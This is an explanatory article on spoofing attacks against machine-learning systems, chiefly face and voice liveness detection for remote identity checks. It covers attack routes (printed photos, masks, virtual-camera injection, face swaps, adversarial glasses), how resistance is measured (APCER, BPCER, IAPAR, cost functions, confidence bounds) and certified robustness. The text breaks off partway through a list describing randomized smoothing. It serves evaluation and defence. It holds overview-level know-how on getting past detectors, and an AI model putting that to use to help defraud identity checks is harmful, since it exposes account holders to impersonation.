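# Spoofing attacks on machine-learning models: measuring and certifying resistance

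## What spoofing attacks on learned models are

In a spoofing attack, an attacker gives a machine-learning model a forged input so that the model accepts it as coming from a genuine person, object or source. For example, a fraudster might hold a customer's photograph up to a bank's camera or play a cloned voice down a telephone line. These models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so finding out which forgeries a model will accept requires testing or proof.

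Most of the vocabulary of spoofing comes from biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, but other systems can be spoofed too. A driver-assistance camera may read a speed limit from a fake sign that a prankster printed. A LiDAR unit, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, can register an obstacle that does not exist when an attacker fires well-timed pulses at it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language-model provider puts in its model's choice of words, and a forger who reproduces the pattern can make a detector attribute the forged text to that provider.

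Biometrics has an international standard on spoofing, the ISO/IEC 30107 series. Its third part, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A bona fide presentation, by contrast, is ordinary use in the way the system's policy intends, including clumsy use by people with little training. The definition of an attack depends on the user's purpose, which software cannot observe. Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of patterned contact lenses, which someone may wear to deceive an iris scanner or because they look nice. The slides therefore refer to detecting "suspicious" presentations.

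### One identity check, from camera to decision

Suppose a woman opens a bank account from her phone. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical sequence: the app photographs her identity document, reads the document's contactless chip if there is one, and takes a selfie to compare with the portrait. The issuer has digitally signed the data on the chip, so the bank can verify that the portrait is authentic. The selfie has no such signature, so the bank must work out from the data it receives whether a living customer was in front of the camera. The selfie passes through five stages before the bank decides.

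1. **Sensor.** The phone's camera turns light into pixels.
2. **Transmission.** The operating system hands the frames to the app, and the app sends them to the bank's server or to a contractor's.
3. **Spoofing detector.** A model scores how likely it is that the input is forged. For faces, people often call this liveness detection. It usually runs before the comparison of faces, as Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, explain, so that only a genuine sample goes on to the matcher.
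4. **Face matcher.** A second model converts the selfie and the reference portrait into lists of numbers and computes how similar the two lists are.
5. **Threshold.** The system compares the scores with limits that the operator has set, and accepts or rejects.

Let *x* be the selfie and *r* the reference portrait. Let *d*(*x*) be the detector's score, which is high when the input looks forged, and *s*(*x*, *r*) the matcher's similarity score. With thresholds *a* and *b*, the system accepts when *d*(*x*) < *a* and *s*(*x*, *r*) ≥ *b*. Raising *b* rejects more strangers but also more customers, and lowering *a* rejects more forgeries but also more genuine selfies. Some designs merge the two scores into one and apply a single threshold.

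Even a good face matcher needs a detector in front of it, because a matcher measures only resemblance, and a sharp photograph of the victim resembles the victim. In *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Marcel (2025) gives an example of four biometric systems that accepted between 88.5% and 95% of presentation attacks on their own, but only between roughly 2.6% and 5.7% when their scores were combined with a detector's. Marcel also concludes from tests of deep face-recognition networks that the more accurate recognisers were more vulnerable.

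### Where the forgery enters

Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, worried about "security holes" in systems that work remotely with no attendant present. They listed eight points of attack. An attacker can show a fake to the sensor, replay a recording on the line leading from it, tamper with the extraction of features or with the features themselves, corrupt the matcher, alter the stored references or the line that carries them, or override the final decision. A year later, in *Biometrics 101*, Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002) expanded the list to eleven points, including enrolment (the step at which a person first registers) and the protected application itself. They judged the greatest threat to be the presentation, "either physically or electronically", of fake or previously acquired biometrics.

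The field still divides spoofing attacks into presentation attacks and injection attacks. A presentation attack presents a fake to the sensor, using a printed photo, a tablet screen, a mask or a loudspeaker. The sensor works as intended and records the fake. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds forged data into the system behind it. Most of the other places where a system can be attacked belong to ordinary computer security. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon (2024), sets them aside by assuming that the operator has secured the app and the server.

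An injection requires forged content and a way to bypass the camera. The most common way to bypass it is a virtual camera, a program that the operating system treats as a real camera but that delivers whatever video the user chooses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the attacker plays prepared images or video of the victim, and a more elaborate one, in which a real camera films the attacker and software swaps in the victim's face before the video reaches the app. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics told an industry conference that attackers can target the camera feed, the app or device, or the connection from the app to the remote service. He listed six methods, ranging from virtual cameras and capture cards to intercepting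 data in transit. The methods vary widely in effectiveness, and he said phone emulators mostly fail against systems built to detect injection.

The word "deepfake" describes the content of a forgery but not how it reaches the system, so a deepfake can be used in either kind of attack. A synthetic video is a presentation attack when it is held up to the camera on a tablet, and an injection attack when it is sent through a virtual camera. Injection attacks don't require synthetic material. Xu and colleagues include digital replay, in which the attacker injects a real recording of the victim. Such a recording contains no trace of printing, display or synthesis, so a detector that relies on these traces can't detect it.

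The same split applies one step earlier in the bank's procedure, when the app photographs the identity document. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud, separates forgeries shown to the camera from forgeries inserted digitally, because the second kind may never involve a physical document or a camera. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only attacks at the capture device, while a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection.

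### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker may want the system to mistake him for a particular person, or may only want it not to recognise him. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a NIST test of spoofing detectors, calls these aims impersonation and evasion. ISO/IEC calls someone with the first aim an impostor and someone with the second a concealer. The fraudster at the bank is an impostor. A person on a watchlist who wears a mask past a camera is a concealer, and so is someone who tries to register a second time under a new name. ISO/IEC also mentions a more sympathetic concealer, a phone's owner who is being forced to unlock it and wants it to refuse.

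Impersonation is always evasion as well, since someone who looks like another person doesn't look like himself. But a person can evade recognition without impersonating anyone, for example by wearing a generic silicone mask that doesn't resemble any enrolled user. Ngan and colleagues therefore tested the two tasks separately. Algorithms detecting impersonation generally did better than those detecting evasion, even on the same attacks, so a detector's performance on one task is poor evidence of its performance on the other.

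### Passive and active detection

A passive detector analyzes what the sensor records without requiring the user to do anything, while an active detector introduces a stimulus and checks the response.

The classic passive cues are texture and motion. Paper and screens reproduce skin imperfectly, and a photograph moves as one flat sheet, whereas a real head turns in front of its background. Early detectors measured these cues with hand-designed formulas. Newer ones are deep networks that learn their own cues from examples of real and fake faces, and they may learn incidental ones. In the NIST test, several developers' algorithms easily detected printed photos and tablet screens when the edge of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands were in view. When the testers zoomed in past the edges, every algorithm made more errors, in some cases many more. An attacker can also keep the edges out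 of view by moving closer to the camera.

Extra hardware provides better cues, which can also be passive. A depth sensor shows that a photograph is flat, and a thermal camera shows whether heat is distributed as it is on a real face. Many printing inks almost vanish in near-infrared light. According to Marcel, skin is easy to distinguish from other materials at wavelengths around 1,450 nanometres. But a bank cannot fit new sensors to its customers' phones.

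Active detection usually means challenge and response. The app tells the user to blink, turn her head or read out a phrase, and an attacker has to produce the right response on the spot. A photograph can't do this, but a live face swap can, because the software repaints the attacker's face as he blinks and turns. Newer challenges therefore test for things that such software renders badly. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described one at the same conference as Allgrove. The phone displays shapes in random order, and the system looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. The face-swap software would have to render the correct reflection in real time without knowing which shape comes next. This is harder than reproducing a blink or a turn, though face-swap tools vary widely. Of two apps that Schuckers showed, one matched the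 target in every frame and the other could not follow the subject's movements. Bolle and colleagues had already noted in 2002 that trainable speech software would help attackers answer spoken prompts.

Device checks examine where the video came from rather than the face in it. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues use the web browser to request unusual frame heights and frame rates from the camera, then record what the camera delivers and how long the change takes. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, whereas a virtual one only has to update software. In one pair of example sessions, the real camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual camera on four of six requests. The check actively probes the device without the user seeing it. No single measurement is reliable across all the phones, browsers and programs in use, so the group trained a model on the combined measurements.

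Rantahalvari and colleagues tried to detect attacks with the phone's motion sensors, reasoning that a person taking a selfie never holds the phone perfectly still. In tests with 30 participants and one phone, two of their detectors rejected every simulated attack in which the phone lay on a table or mount, but the stricter of the two accepted 32% of all simulated attacks. They also concede that an attacker holding a tampered phone can feed in false video while the motion sensors record real hand movement.

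Each cue helps detect attacks by a particular route. Texture analysis does little to detect an injected recording of the real victim, and a camera check cannot detect a mask. The term "liveness detection" is also slightly misleading. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines liveness as the state of being alive, shown by anatomy, reactions or behaviour, and a man in a silicone mask is alive and can blink when told to.

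### Adversarial examples and four hard cases

Research on spoofing developed alongside research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often by optimisation against a model, so that the model gets it wrong. In the standard formulation, a model *f* classifies an input *x* correctly, and the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some small limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is wrong or equals a particular wrong answer of his choosing. If he can compute how the model's error responds to each pixel, he can repeatedly nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The result can look unchanged to a person. An adversarial patch confines the change to one region, such as a sticker, but the change there can be large and conspicuous.

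Spoofing describes what an input pretends to be. "Adversarial example" describes how the attacker made the model fail. An input can therefore be one, the other, both or neither:

| Input | Forges an identity or source? | Optimised against a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo of the victim | Yes | No |
| Ordinary picture with perturbed pixels | No | Yes |
| Printed glasses designed to impersonate someone | Yes | Yes |
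| Genuine user who resembles the victim | No | No |

Spoofing a face-recognition model with a printed photo requires no mathematics or knowledge of the model. Marcel recalls that in 2019, primary-school children in China showed that a photograph of the owner's face would open a face-recognition locker. The children knew nothing about the model inside.

The perturbed picture is the textbook adversarial example. Someone slightly changes the pixels in a photo of a dog, and a classifier labels the dog a teapot. The model is wrong, but nobody has impersonated anyone. If an attacker adds the same sort of noise to a stolen photo of a bank customer and injects the photo to get past the spoofing detector, the input also forges an identity, so it belongs in the row with the glasses.

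Printed glasses are difficult for a spoofing detector because the wearer is a real person, so the skin, depth, warmth and blinking are all real and only the frames are false. The attacker computes a colour pattern that pushes a face matcher towards the victim's identity, prints it on a pair of frames and wears them. Xu and colleagues note that physical patterns of this kind usually take expertise, computing power and many runs of the target model, and that the attacker normally starts with a digital version and then has to make it work in the physical world.

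When a system confuses a woman with a look-alike, such as her twin, the matcher has made an ordinary mistake, because the look-alike has not forged or optimised anything. Such mistakes are usually measured by the false accept rate, which Adler (2007) describes as the measure of resistance to "zero-effort" attackers. Bolle and colleagues borrow the term "lambs" from speech research for enrolled users whom strangers match unusually often. Intent makes this case harder to classify than the table suggests. A twin who deliberately opens her sister's account is committing fraud, and the NIST slides list a zero-effort attack in the same diagram as fake fingers and face photos. But the face she presents is her own, so a spoofing detector that passes it has worked correctly, and only the matcher or some other evidence can stop her.

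### What the attacker knows

An attacker's ability to optimise an attack depends on his access to the model. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and it usually specifies first whether the attack is white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's design and learned parameters, so he can calculate directly which changes will do most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be scores or just "accepted" or "rejected". He can still make progress by trial and error, or he can use a transfer attack, which he builds on his own substitute model in the hope that it also works on the target.

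Biometrics engineers knew the trial-and-error version before the term "adversarial examples" was in use. *Biometrics 101* describes a "hill climbing attack", in which an intruder submits data to the matcher, sees the score, and keeps adjusting the data until the score is high enough. An obvious defence is to hide the score and limit the number of attempts. A detector that runs inside a phone app is harder to protect because everyone who installs the app receives a copy of the model.

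Xu and colleagues rate presentation and deepfake attacks as highly likely, digital replay as moderately likely, and digital adversarial attacks, which they say require access to the victim's model, as unlikely. They base these ratings on judgement rather than a count of incidents. The ranking roughly fits the case of the schoolchildren and their photograph, since an attacker with a simple method that works has little reason to optimise.

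### Two meanings of "certified"

Researchers on adversarial examples and vendors of identity checks both describe systems as certified, and they mean different things by it.

A mathematical certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated region. For an input *x* and radius *R*, this means that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *R* of *x*. The largest *R* for which the proof holds is the certified radius. The proof covers every attacker, even a white-box attacker with unlimited time, as long as the altered input stays inside the region. A printed photo of the victim generally falls outside it, because the photo differs from a live selfie in millions of pixels and was not made by slightly changing a picture of the attacker. The proof also takes the model's output at *x* as given. If a detector wrongly passes the photo, a certificate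 around the photo would show only that the detector makes the same mistake on every input within the certified radius.

A laboratory certificate is a statement by a test laboratory or certification body that one version of a product met the requirements of a standard or test programme. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, runs such programmes for biometrics. The evidence comes from trials in which testers attack the product with photos, masks and other instruments and count how many attempts succeed. Unlike a proof about pixels, these trials test the whole product against the sort of forgery that criminals use. But they cover only a sample of possible attacks, and ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured with one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that a second laboratory may not reproduce them.

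## How resistance to spoofing is measured

Testers measure a spoofing detector by showing it forgeries and honest users and counting its mistakes on each. The ISO/IEC (2024) testing standard requires any report on a detector to include two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector passes as genuine. A species is a class of fakes made by the same method, such as printed photos or silicone masks. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest presentations that the detector rejects as attacks.

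In the bank's procedure, the detector passes a selfie *x* when its score *d*(*x*) is below the threshold *a*. For *N*ₖ attacks of species *k* and *M* bona fide presentations:

APCERₖ(*a*) = (number of the *N*ₖ attacks with *d*(*x*) < *a*) / *N*ₖ

BPCER(*a*) = (number of the *M* bona fide presentations with *d*(*x*) ≥ *a*) / *M*

If a detector accepts 3 of 150 mask presentations as genuine, its APCER for masks is 2%. If it rejects 30 of 3,000 genuine selfies, its BPCER is 1%.

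Sometimes a detector gives no answer, for instance because the software cannot process the image. ISO/IEC require evaluators to report non-response rates separately and let them decide when a non-response also counts as an error. In their NIST test, Ngan and colleagues counted every non-response as a detected attack, which lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

### From the detector to the whole system

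A forgery that passes the detector must still match the victim. The impostor attack presentation accept rate, IAPAR, therefore tests detector and matcher together. With the matcher's similarity score *s*(*x*, *r*) and threshold *b*:

IAPARₖ(*a*, *b*) = (number of the *N*ₖ impostor attacks with *d*(*x*) < *a* and *s*(*x*, *r*) ≥ *b*) / *N*ₖ

Testers have to measure this rate directly, because it can't be calculated from the two models' separate rates. Suppose that, tested separately on the same masks, the detector passes 20% and the matcher accepts 30%. If the two outcomes are independent, 6% of masks pass both. But well-made masks may tend to fool both models, and then the figure could be as high as 20%. It could also be zero, if the masks that get past the detector are the ones that look least like the victim.

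The ordinary false accept rate is not a substitute for IAPAR either, because it counts only strangers who present their own face or voice. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a speaker verification system, the voice counterpart of a face matcher, with a false accept rate of 0.01%. Cloned voices from all three synthesis systems tested still passed at high rates. The cloned voices' average similarity to the victim was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person.

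A matcher can achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting almost everybody. In an example in the ISO/IEC standard, one threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% but rejects 65% of genuine users, while a lower threshold gives 41% and rejects 1%. The standard therefore requires testers to also report RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate, which is 65% in the first case and 42% in the second. RIAPAR accounts for the rejected users that IAPAR leaves out, but it gives a successful attack and a rejected genuine user equal weight. A bank would be unlikely to want the second threshold, despite its lower RIAPAR, if it let in 41% of attackers.

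### Thresholds and the trade-off curve

APCER and BPCER trade off as the threshold changes. The detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the two rates at every threshold, with APCER on the horizontal axis and BPCER on the vertical. A better detector has a curve closer to the bottom left corner.

Two detectors' curves can cross, and then neither is better at every threshold. Ngan and colleagues reported two points from each curve: APCER when BPCER is 1%, which suits a border gate with long queues and few frauds, and BPCER when APCER is 1%, which suits access to a bank account. On one undisclosed kind of impersonation attack, the algorithm iproov-000 did best at the second point, rejecting 6.9% of genuine images. At the first point it ranked below the tenth-place algorithm, which missed 47% of attacks, so it missed at least that many. The algorithm kakao-001 did best at the first point,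 missing 7% of attacks, but rejected 10.5% of genuine images at the second.

A tester who publishes a single number therefore has to state which error they held fixed. In the standard's shorthand, BPCER20 is the BPCER when APCER is 5%, or one in 20. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, adds BPCER100 for an APCER of 1% and BPCER10 for 10%. Busch, who convenes the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the standard, tells testers not to average a detector's two error rates to summarise it, and the standard also rules out such aggregates.

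### A separate rate for each species

The standard also requires a separate APCER for each species, because an average can hide an attack method that works. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 species with 100 presentations each, and the detector stops every attack from 19 of them but accepts 20 of the 100 from the last. Its error rate across all 2,000 attacks is 1%, but an attacker who knows about the last species succeeds one time in five. Adding 2,000 more printed photos that the detector already catches would halve the average to 0.5% without making the bank any safer.

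ISO/IEC give a more extreme example with ten attack species. One system detects 90% of all attacks, catching every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. Another detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first has the better average but is worse in a security analysis, since anyone who learns of the tenth species can get in every time. It would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that species.

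The NIST results show a spread of this sort. With its threshold set for a BPCER of 1%, the algorithm idrnd-001 let through the following shares of impersonation attacks. NIST has not disclosed what Types 1, 4 and 7 are.

| Attack type | Images | Passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% |
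| Type 1 | 1,119 | 10% |
| Type 4 | 619 | 42% |
| Type 7 | 4,573 | 42% |

Pooling all the images gives an error rate of about 25%. Giving each row equal weight gives 16%, and pooling without Type 7 gives 8%. These calculations use the same algorithm and differ only in the mix of attacks.

To summarise several species, ISO/IEC recommend the highest APCER among those within a stated attack potential, which is a score for the time, skill, knowledge and equipment that an attack needs:

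APCER_AP = the largest APCERₖ among species with attack potential at or below AP

Their reasoning is that an attacker will use the most effective instrument within his means. An attacker who picks a fake at random, or because it is cheap, will have a lower success rate than this maximum. Chance can also inflate the maximum in a small test. If a detector's true error rate were 1% on each of 20 species, a test with 100 independent presentations per species would have about an 81% chance of measuring 3% or more on at least one species. A high maximum from a small test is therefore a reason to test that species again. Even when the maximum is low, species left out of the test may have higher error rates.

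### Equal error rate

Research on fake speech grew up with a different measure. The equal error rate, EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the detector passes the same share of fakes as it rejects of genuine recordings. In a finite test the two shares rarely coincide exactly, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) uses the threshold *a*\* at which they are closest and takes their mean:

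EER = [APCER(*a*\*) + BPCER(*a*\*)] / 2

Here APCER is a rate over all the fakes in the data set, whatever their species.

EER is convenient for comparing models because nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. But it is of little use for judging a product, because the evaluator uses the correct answers to find *a*\* separately for each data set, whereas an operator has to fix one threshold before the attacks arrive. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio detectors, therefore reports accuracy at a single threshold and treats EER as over-optimistic.

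A detector's error rate in use can be much higher than its EER. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) describes a speech detector with an EER of 11.2% on the ITW data set. When the threshold came from another data set, as it would in practice, the average of the detector's two error rates was 39.5%. It rejected 78.7% of genuine speech but, given that average, accepted only about 0.3% of fakes, so a test on fakes alone would have missed the problem.

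This failure does not change the equal error rate (EER). If a new microphone adds the same amount to every score, the gap between genuine and fake recordings stays the same, and the threshold at which the EER is calculated shifts by that amount too. But a system still using the old threshold will reject far more genuine callers.

### Detection cost functions

EER also gives the two errors equal weight and does not account for the speaker verifier behind the detector. A detection cost function instead multiplies each error rate by a penalty for that error and by how often the operator expects the situation in which it can occur, then adds the results. NIST has used such functions to evaluate speaker verification since 1996. *t-DCF* (2018) extended the idea to spoofing with the tandem detection cost function, and Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues simplified it in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing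 Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020).

The tandem function, t-DCF, assumes three kinds of caller: the genuine customer, a stranger using his own voice, and a spoofer. The system should accept only the first. Let πₜ, πₙ and πₛ be the expected shares of the three, and let *C*ₘ, *C*ₙ and *C*ₛ be the costs of rejecting a customer, accepting a stranger and accepting a spoof. Write *A* for the detector's APCER and *B* for its BPCER. On its own, the verifier rejects a share *u* of customers and accepts a share *v* of strangers and *w* of spoofs. Then:

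t-DCF = *C*ₘπₜ[*B* + (1 − *B*)*u*] + *C*ₙπₙ(1 − *B*)*v* + *C*ₛπₛ*Aw*

The system rejects a customer if either the detector or the verifier that follows it rejects her. It accepts a stranger or a spoofer only if both models do. The accept rate for spoofs is the product *Aw* if the two models err independently, but that assumption failed for masks of varying quality.

Suppose a bank expects 94% customers, 1% strangers and 5% spoofers, and sets the cost of rejecting a customer at 1 and of accepting a stranger or a spoofer at 10. If *A* = 5%, *B* = 2%, *u* = *v* = 1% and *w* = 80%, the three terms are about 0.028, 0.001 and 0.020, for a total of 0.049. To make such totals easier to interpret, Kinnunen and colleagues divide them by the cost of accepting everyone or the cost of rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. Here those costs are 0.6 and 0.94, so the normalised cost is 0.049/0.6, or about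 0.08. Without the detector it would be 0.68. A value above 1 means that one of those two policies would serve the bank better than its current system.

The score depends heavily on its weights. With the verifier fixed, the formula reduces to a constant plus 0.93*B* + 0.40*A*, so one percentage point of BPCER adds more to the score than two points of APCER. A developer who tunes a detector to this score will accept quite a few successful spoofs to avoid rejecting customers. The assumed share of spoofs has a similar effect. With the same error rates and the same 1% of strangers, the detector is worth having only if spoofs make up more than about one attempt in 390. Below that, its wrongful rejections of customers do more harm than the fraud it prevents. As Kinnunen and colleagues stress, these shares are the evaluator's beliefs about the application, and they need not match the proportions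 in the test data. *t-DCF* found that competing detectors scored similarly at low assumed shares of spoofing, but that at higher shares their ranking differed from the ranking by EER.

The tandem function needs separate scores from a detector and a verifier, but some newer systems produce only one. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed an "architecture-agnostic" version for any system with a single final score and threshold *t*:

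a-DCF(*t*) = *C*ₘπₜ*P*ₘ(*t*) + *C*ₙπₙ*P*ₙ(*t*) + *C*ₛπₛ*P*ₛ(*t*)

*P*ₘ is the share of customers whom the whole system rejects. *P*ₙ and *P*ₛ are the shares of strangers and spoofs that it accepts, so *P*ₛ is an IAPAR over all the spoofs together. Because *P*ₛ is calculated by counting final decisions, the formula needs no independence assumption. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) adopts the measure and assumes that 5% of attempts are spoofs.

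An experiment by Shim and colleagues illustrates why the whole system needs a score. They put a speaker verifier in front of a spoofing detector. With the verifier's threshold at 0.05, the EER was 0.65% between customers and spoofs but 44.45% between customers and strangers, little better than guessing. With the threshold at 0.5, both EERs were below 1%, and the a-DCF, assuming 1% spoofs, fell from 0.43 to 0.05. The group advises against a single EER that pools strangers and spoofs, because its value changes with the number of each in the data set.

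Cost functions share some of EER's faults. The minimum cost, the figure usually reported, also relies on a threshold that the evaluator picks after seeing the answers. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech, ranked detectors by EER in 2015 and 2017. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) explains that the fifth edition moved to a normalised cost function for detectors alone. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) gives the settings: a 5% share of spoofs, a cost of 1 for rejecting genuine speech and a cost of 10 for accepting a fake. The challenge also has an "actual" cost, whose threshold these settings fix in advance. *QBFF* (2026) describes the gap between actual and minimum cost as the penalty for using that fixed threshold. But both costs pool all the fakes, so the average can still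 hide a synthesis method that always fools the detector.

### One notation for spoofing and adversarial examples

Researchers on adversarial examples also count errors, but they combine averages and worst cases differently. For an input *x*, let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. For a forged input, "wrong" means the detector passes it. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered versions of *x* that the threat model allows, including *x* itself. *S*(*x*) is often the set of all *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*.

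| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| APCERₖ | Average of *e*(*x*) over a fixed set of attacks of species *k* |
| Highest APCER | Largest of those averages among the species tested |
| Robust error | Average over *x* of the largest *e*(*x*′) for any *x*′ in *S*(*x*) |
| Robust accuracy | 1 − robust error |
| Accuracy under a known attack | Share of inputs still classified correctly after that attack has altered them within *S*(*x*) |
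| Certified accuracy | Share of inputs classified correctly for which a proof covers all of *S*(*x*) |

Robust error counts an input as a failure if even one allowed alteration fools the model. For a large model nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack algorithm that searches *S*(*x*) for a harmful one. If the algorithm finds one, the input is certainly a failure. If it finds none, a better algorithm might still succeed. Accuracy under known attacks is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof covers the whole set, so it gives a lower bound. For the same model, test inputs and *S*(*x*):

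certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under known attacks

In a hypothetical test, a detector correctly rejects 950 of 1,000 forged selfies. An attack algorithm then gets 250 of those 950 accepted by adding faint noise within a set limit, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A certification method proves that 400 of the selfies would be rejected whatever noise within that limit was added. Robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 70%. The 300 selfies that withstood the attack but were not certified are undecided. A stronger attack could narrow the range by lowering the upper bound, as could a better proof by raising the lower one.

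When a test set contains both honest and forged inputs, evaluators should report robust accuracy separately for each, as they do for error rates with APCER and BPCER. A detector with 70% robust accuracy might have 90% on honest selfies and 50% on forged ones. A certificate around an honest selfie guarantees that small disturbances won't cause a false rejection, which helps the customer but doesn't prevent fraud.

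The highest APCER is also a worst case, but a weaker one than robust error, because it takes the maximum after averaging, whereas robust error takes the worst case for each input first. Suppose printed photos work against 10% of customers and masks against a different 10%. Each species has an APCER of 10%, so the highest is 10%. But an attacker who can choose the right instrument for each victim succeeds against 20%, and robust error would count both groups.

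For masks and photos, however, no one can write down *S*(*x*), because "every silicone mask that a skilled person could make", unlike a limit on pixel changes, is not a precise condition that a computer can check. ISO/IEC note that the possible mixtures for fake fingerprints alone produce tens of thousands of species. APCER thus resembles accuracy under known attacks. It measures how well some testers did with some fakes, and a cleverer tester may do better, since a presentation test provides no proof that limits what other attacks can achieve.

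### What zero successes can establish

Even for the species in the test, a measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of tries. If a detector accepts none of 150 masks, its measured APCER is 0%, but a detector that accepts 1% of masks would get the same result about 22% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound. After *x* successes in *n* independent tries, the bound is the value of *p* at which *x* or fewer successes would have a probability of just 5%. With no successes, that probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

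upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no successes in 150 tries, the upper bound on the true success rate is 1.98% at 95% confidence. A single success raises the bound to about 3.1%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 tries without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. When no tries succeed, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tries. This is called the "rule of three", and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) have a table based on it for false accepts. The 2% bound applies to one species at a time. For 95% confidence in 20 species at once, each with no successes in 150 tries, a simple correction raises the bound for each to 3.9%.

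Other methods of estimating uncertainty can mislead when a test records no errors. Ngan and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the test results. One algorithm let through none of 207 mask images, so every redrawn sample also had zero errors, and the table gives "0 ± 0". The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for zero errors in 207 independent tries is 1.4%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on an audio detector, uses Wilson score intervals for its proportions, which still have some width when there are no errors. For zero errors in 150 tries, the upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 2.5%, close to the two-sided Clopper–Pearson figure of 2.4%.

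All these bounds assume that tries are independent, which is seldom true in spoofing tests. A laboratory may reach 150 presentations by making ten masks and showing each one 15 times. If a given mask either always works or never does, the repetitions add no information. The laboratory has in effect made only ten tries, and the upper bound is 26%. Most tests will fall between this case and full independence. ISO/IEC accordingly say that the uncertainty depends on the number of artefacts and the number of people, and require test reports to give both.

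### Repeated attempts

An attacker seldom has to stop after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each try has an independent success rate of *p* = 2%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 64% chance in fifty. At 20%, the chance in five tries is 67%. A limit on attempts is therefore part of a system's resistance, and the FIDO Alliance added a limit of five to its requirements in 2017. The calculation depends on what *p* refers to, since an "attack presentation" in the standard can be a single attempt or a whole transaction with several. If 2% is the rate for a transaction of five independent tries, the rate per try is 0.4%.

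Tries aren't independent here either, and the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose one mask in ten always works and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts a 41% chance of at least one success in five tries. But an attacker with a single mask has a 10% chance however often he presents it. The formula overstates his chance because it assumes he uses a new, randomly chosen mask on each try.

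But if he has the mask that works, he can get in whenever he likes, and the 10% average badly understates the danger. ISO/IEC call this kind of instrument a "golden fake", and a system with good average detection rates can still fail a security evaluation because of one. To find golden fakes, the standard suggests testing in two phases, first trying many instruments and then concentrating on any that got through. Under the strictest version, an instrument counts as successful if the detector passes it once in each phase.

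Attackers also learn from messages such as "move closer" or "too dark", so someone wearing a mask may do much better on the fifth try than on the first. These messages are meant to help honest users, whose failures are not independent either, since a customer whose skin or lighting the detector handles badly may fail every time. ISO/IEC therefore requires reports on tests of verification systems to state the number of presentations in a transaction, any feedback messages, and what happens after the last failure, such as a 30-second wait or a request for a PIN.

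## Mathematical certificates of robustness and how they are computed

A laboratory can test a detector on only a limited number of masks, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs if a formula describes them. Researchers mostly study three kinds of attacker. The first can spread a fixed total amount of change over the picture, and the usual method of proof is randomized smoothing. The second can change every pixel by up to a small limit, for which the usual method is bound propagation. The third can repaint one small square in any way, and the usual method is masking.

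### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model *F* with a vote among *F*'s answers on many noisy copies of the input. It works with almost any model, because, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out, the only necessary changes come before the input layer and after the output layer. To certify the answer for an input *x*:

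1. Make *N* copies of *x* and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of every copy.
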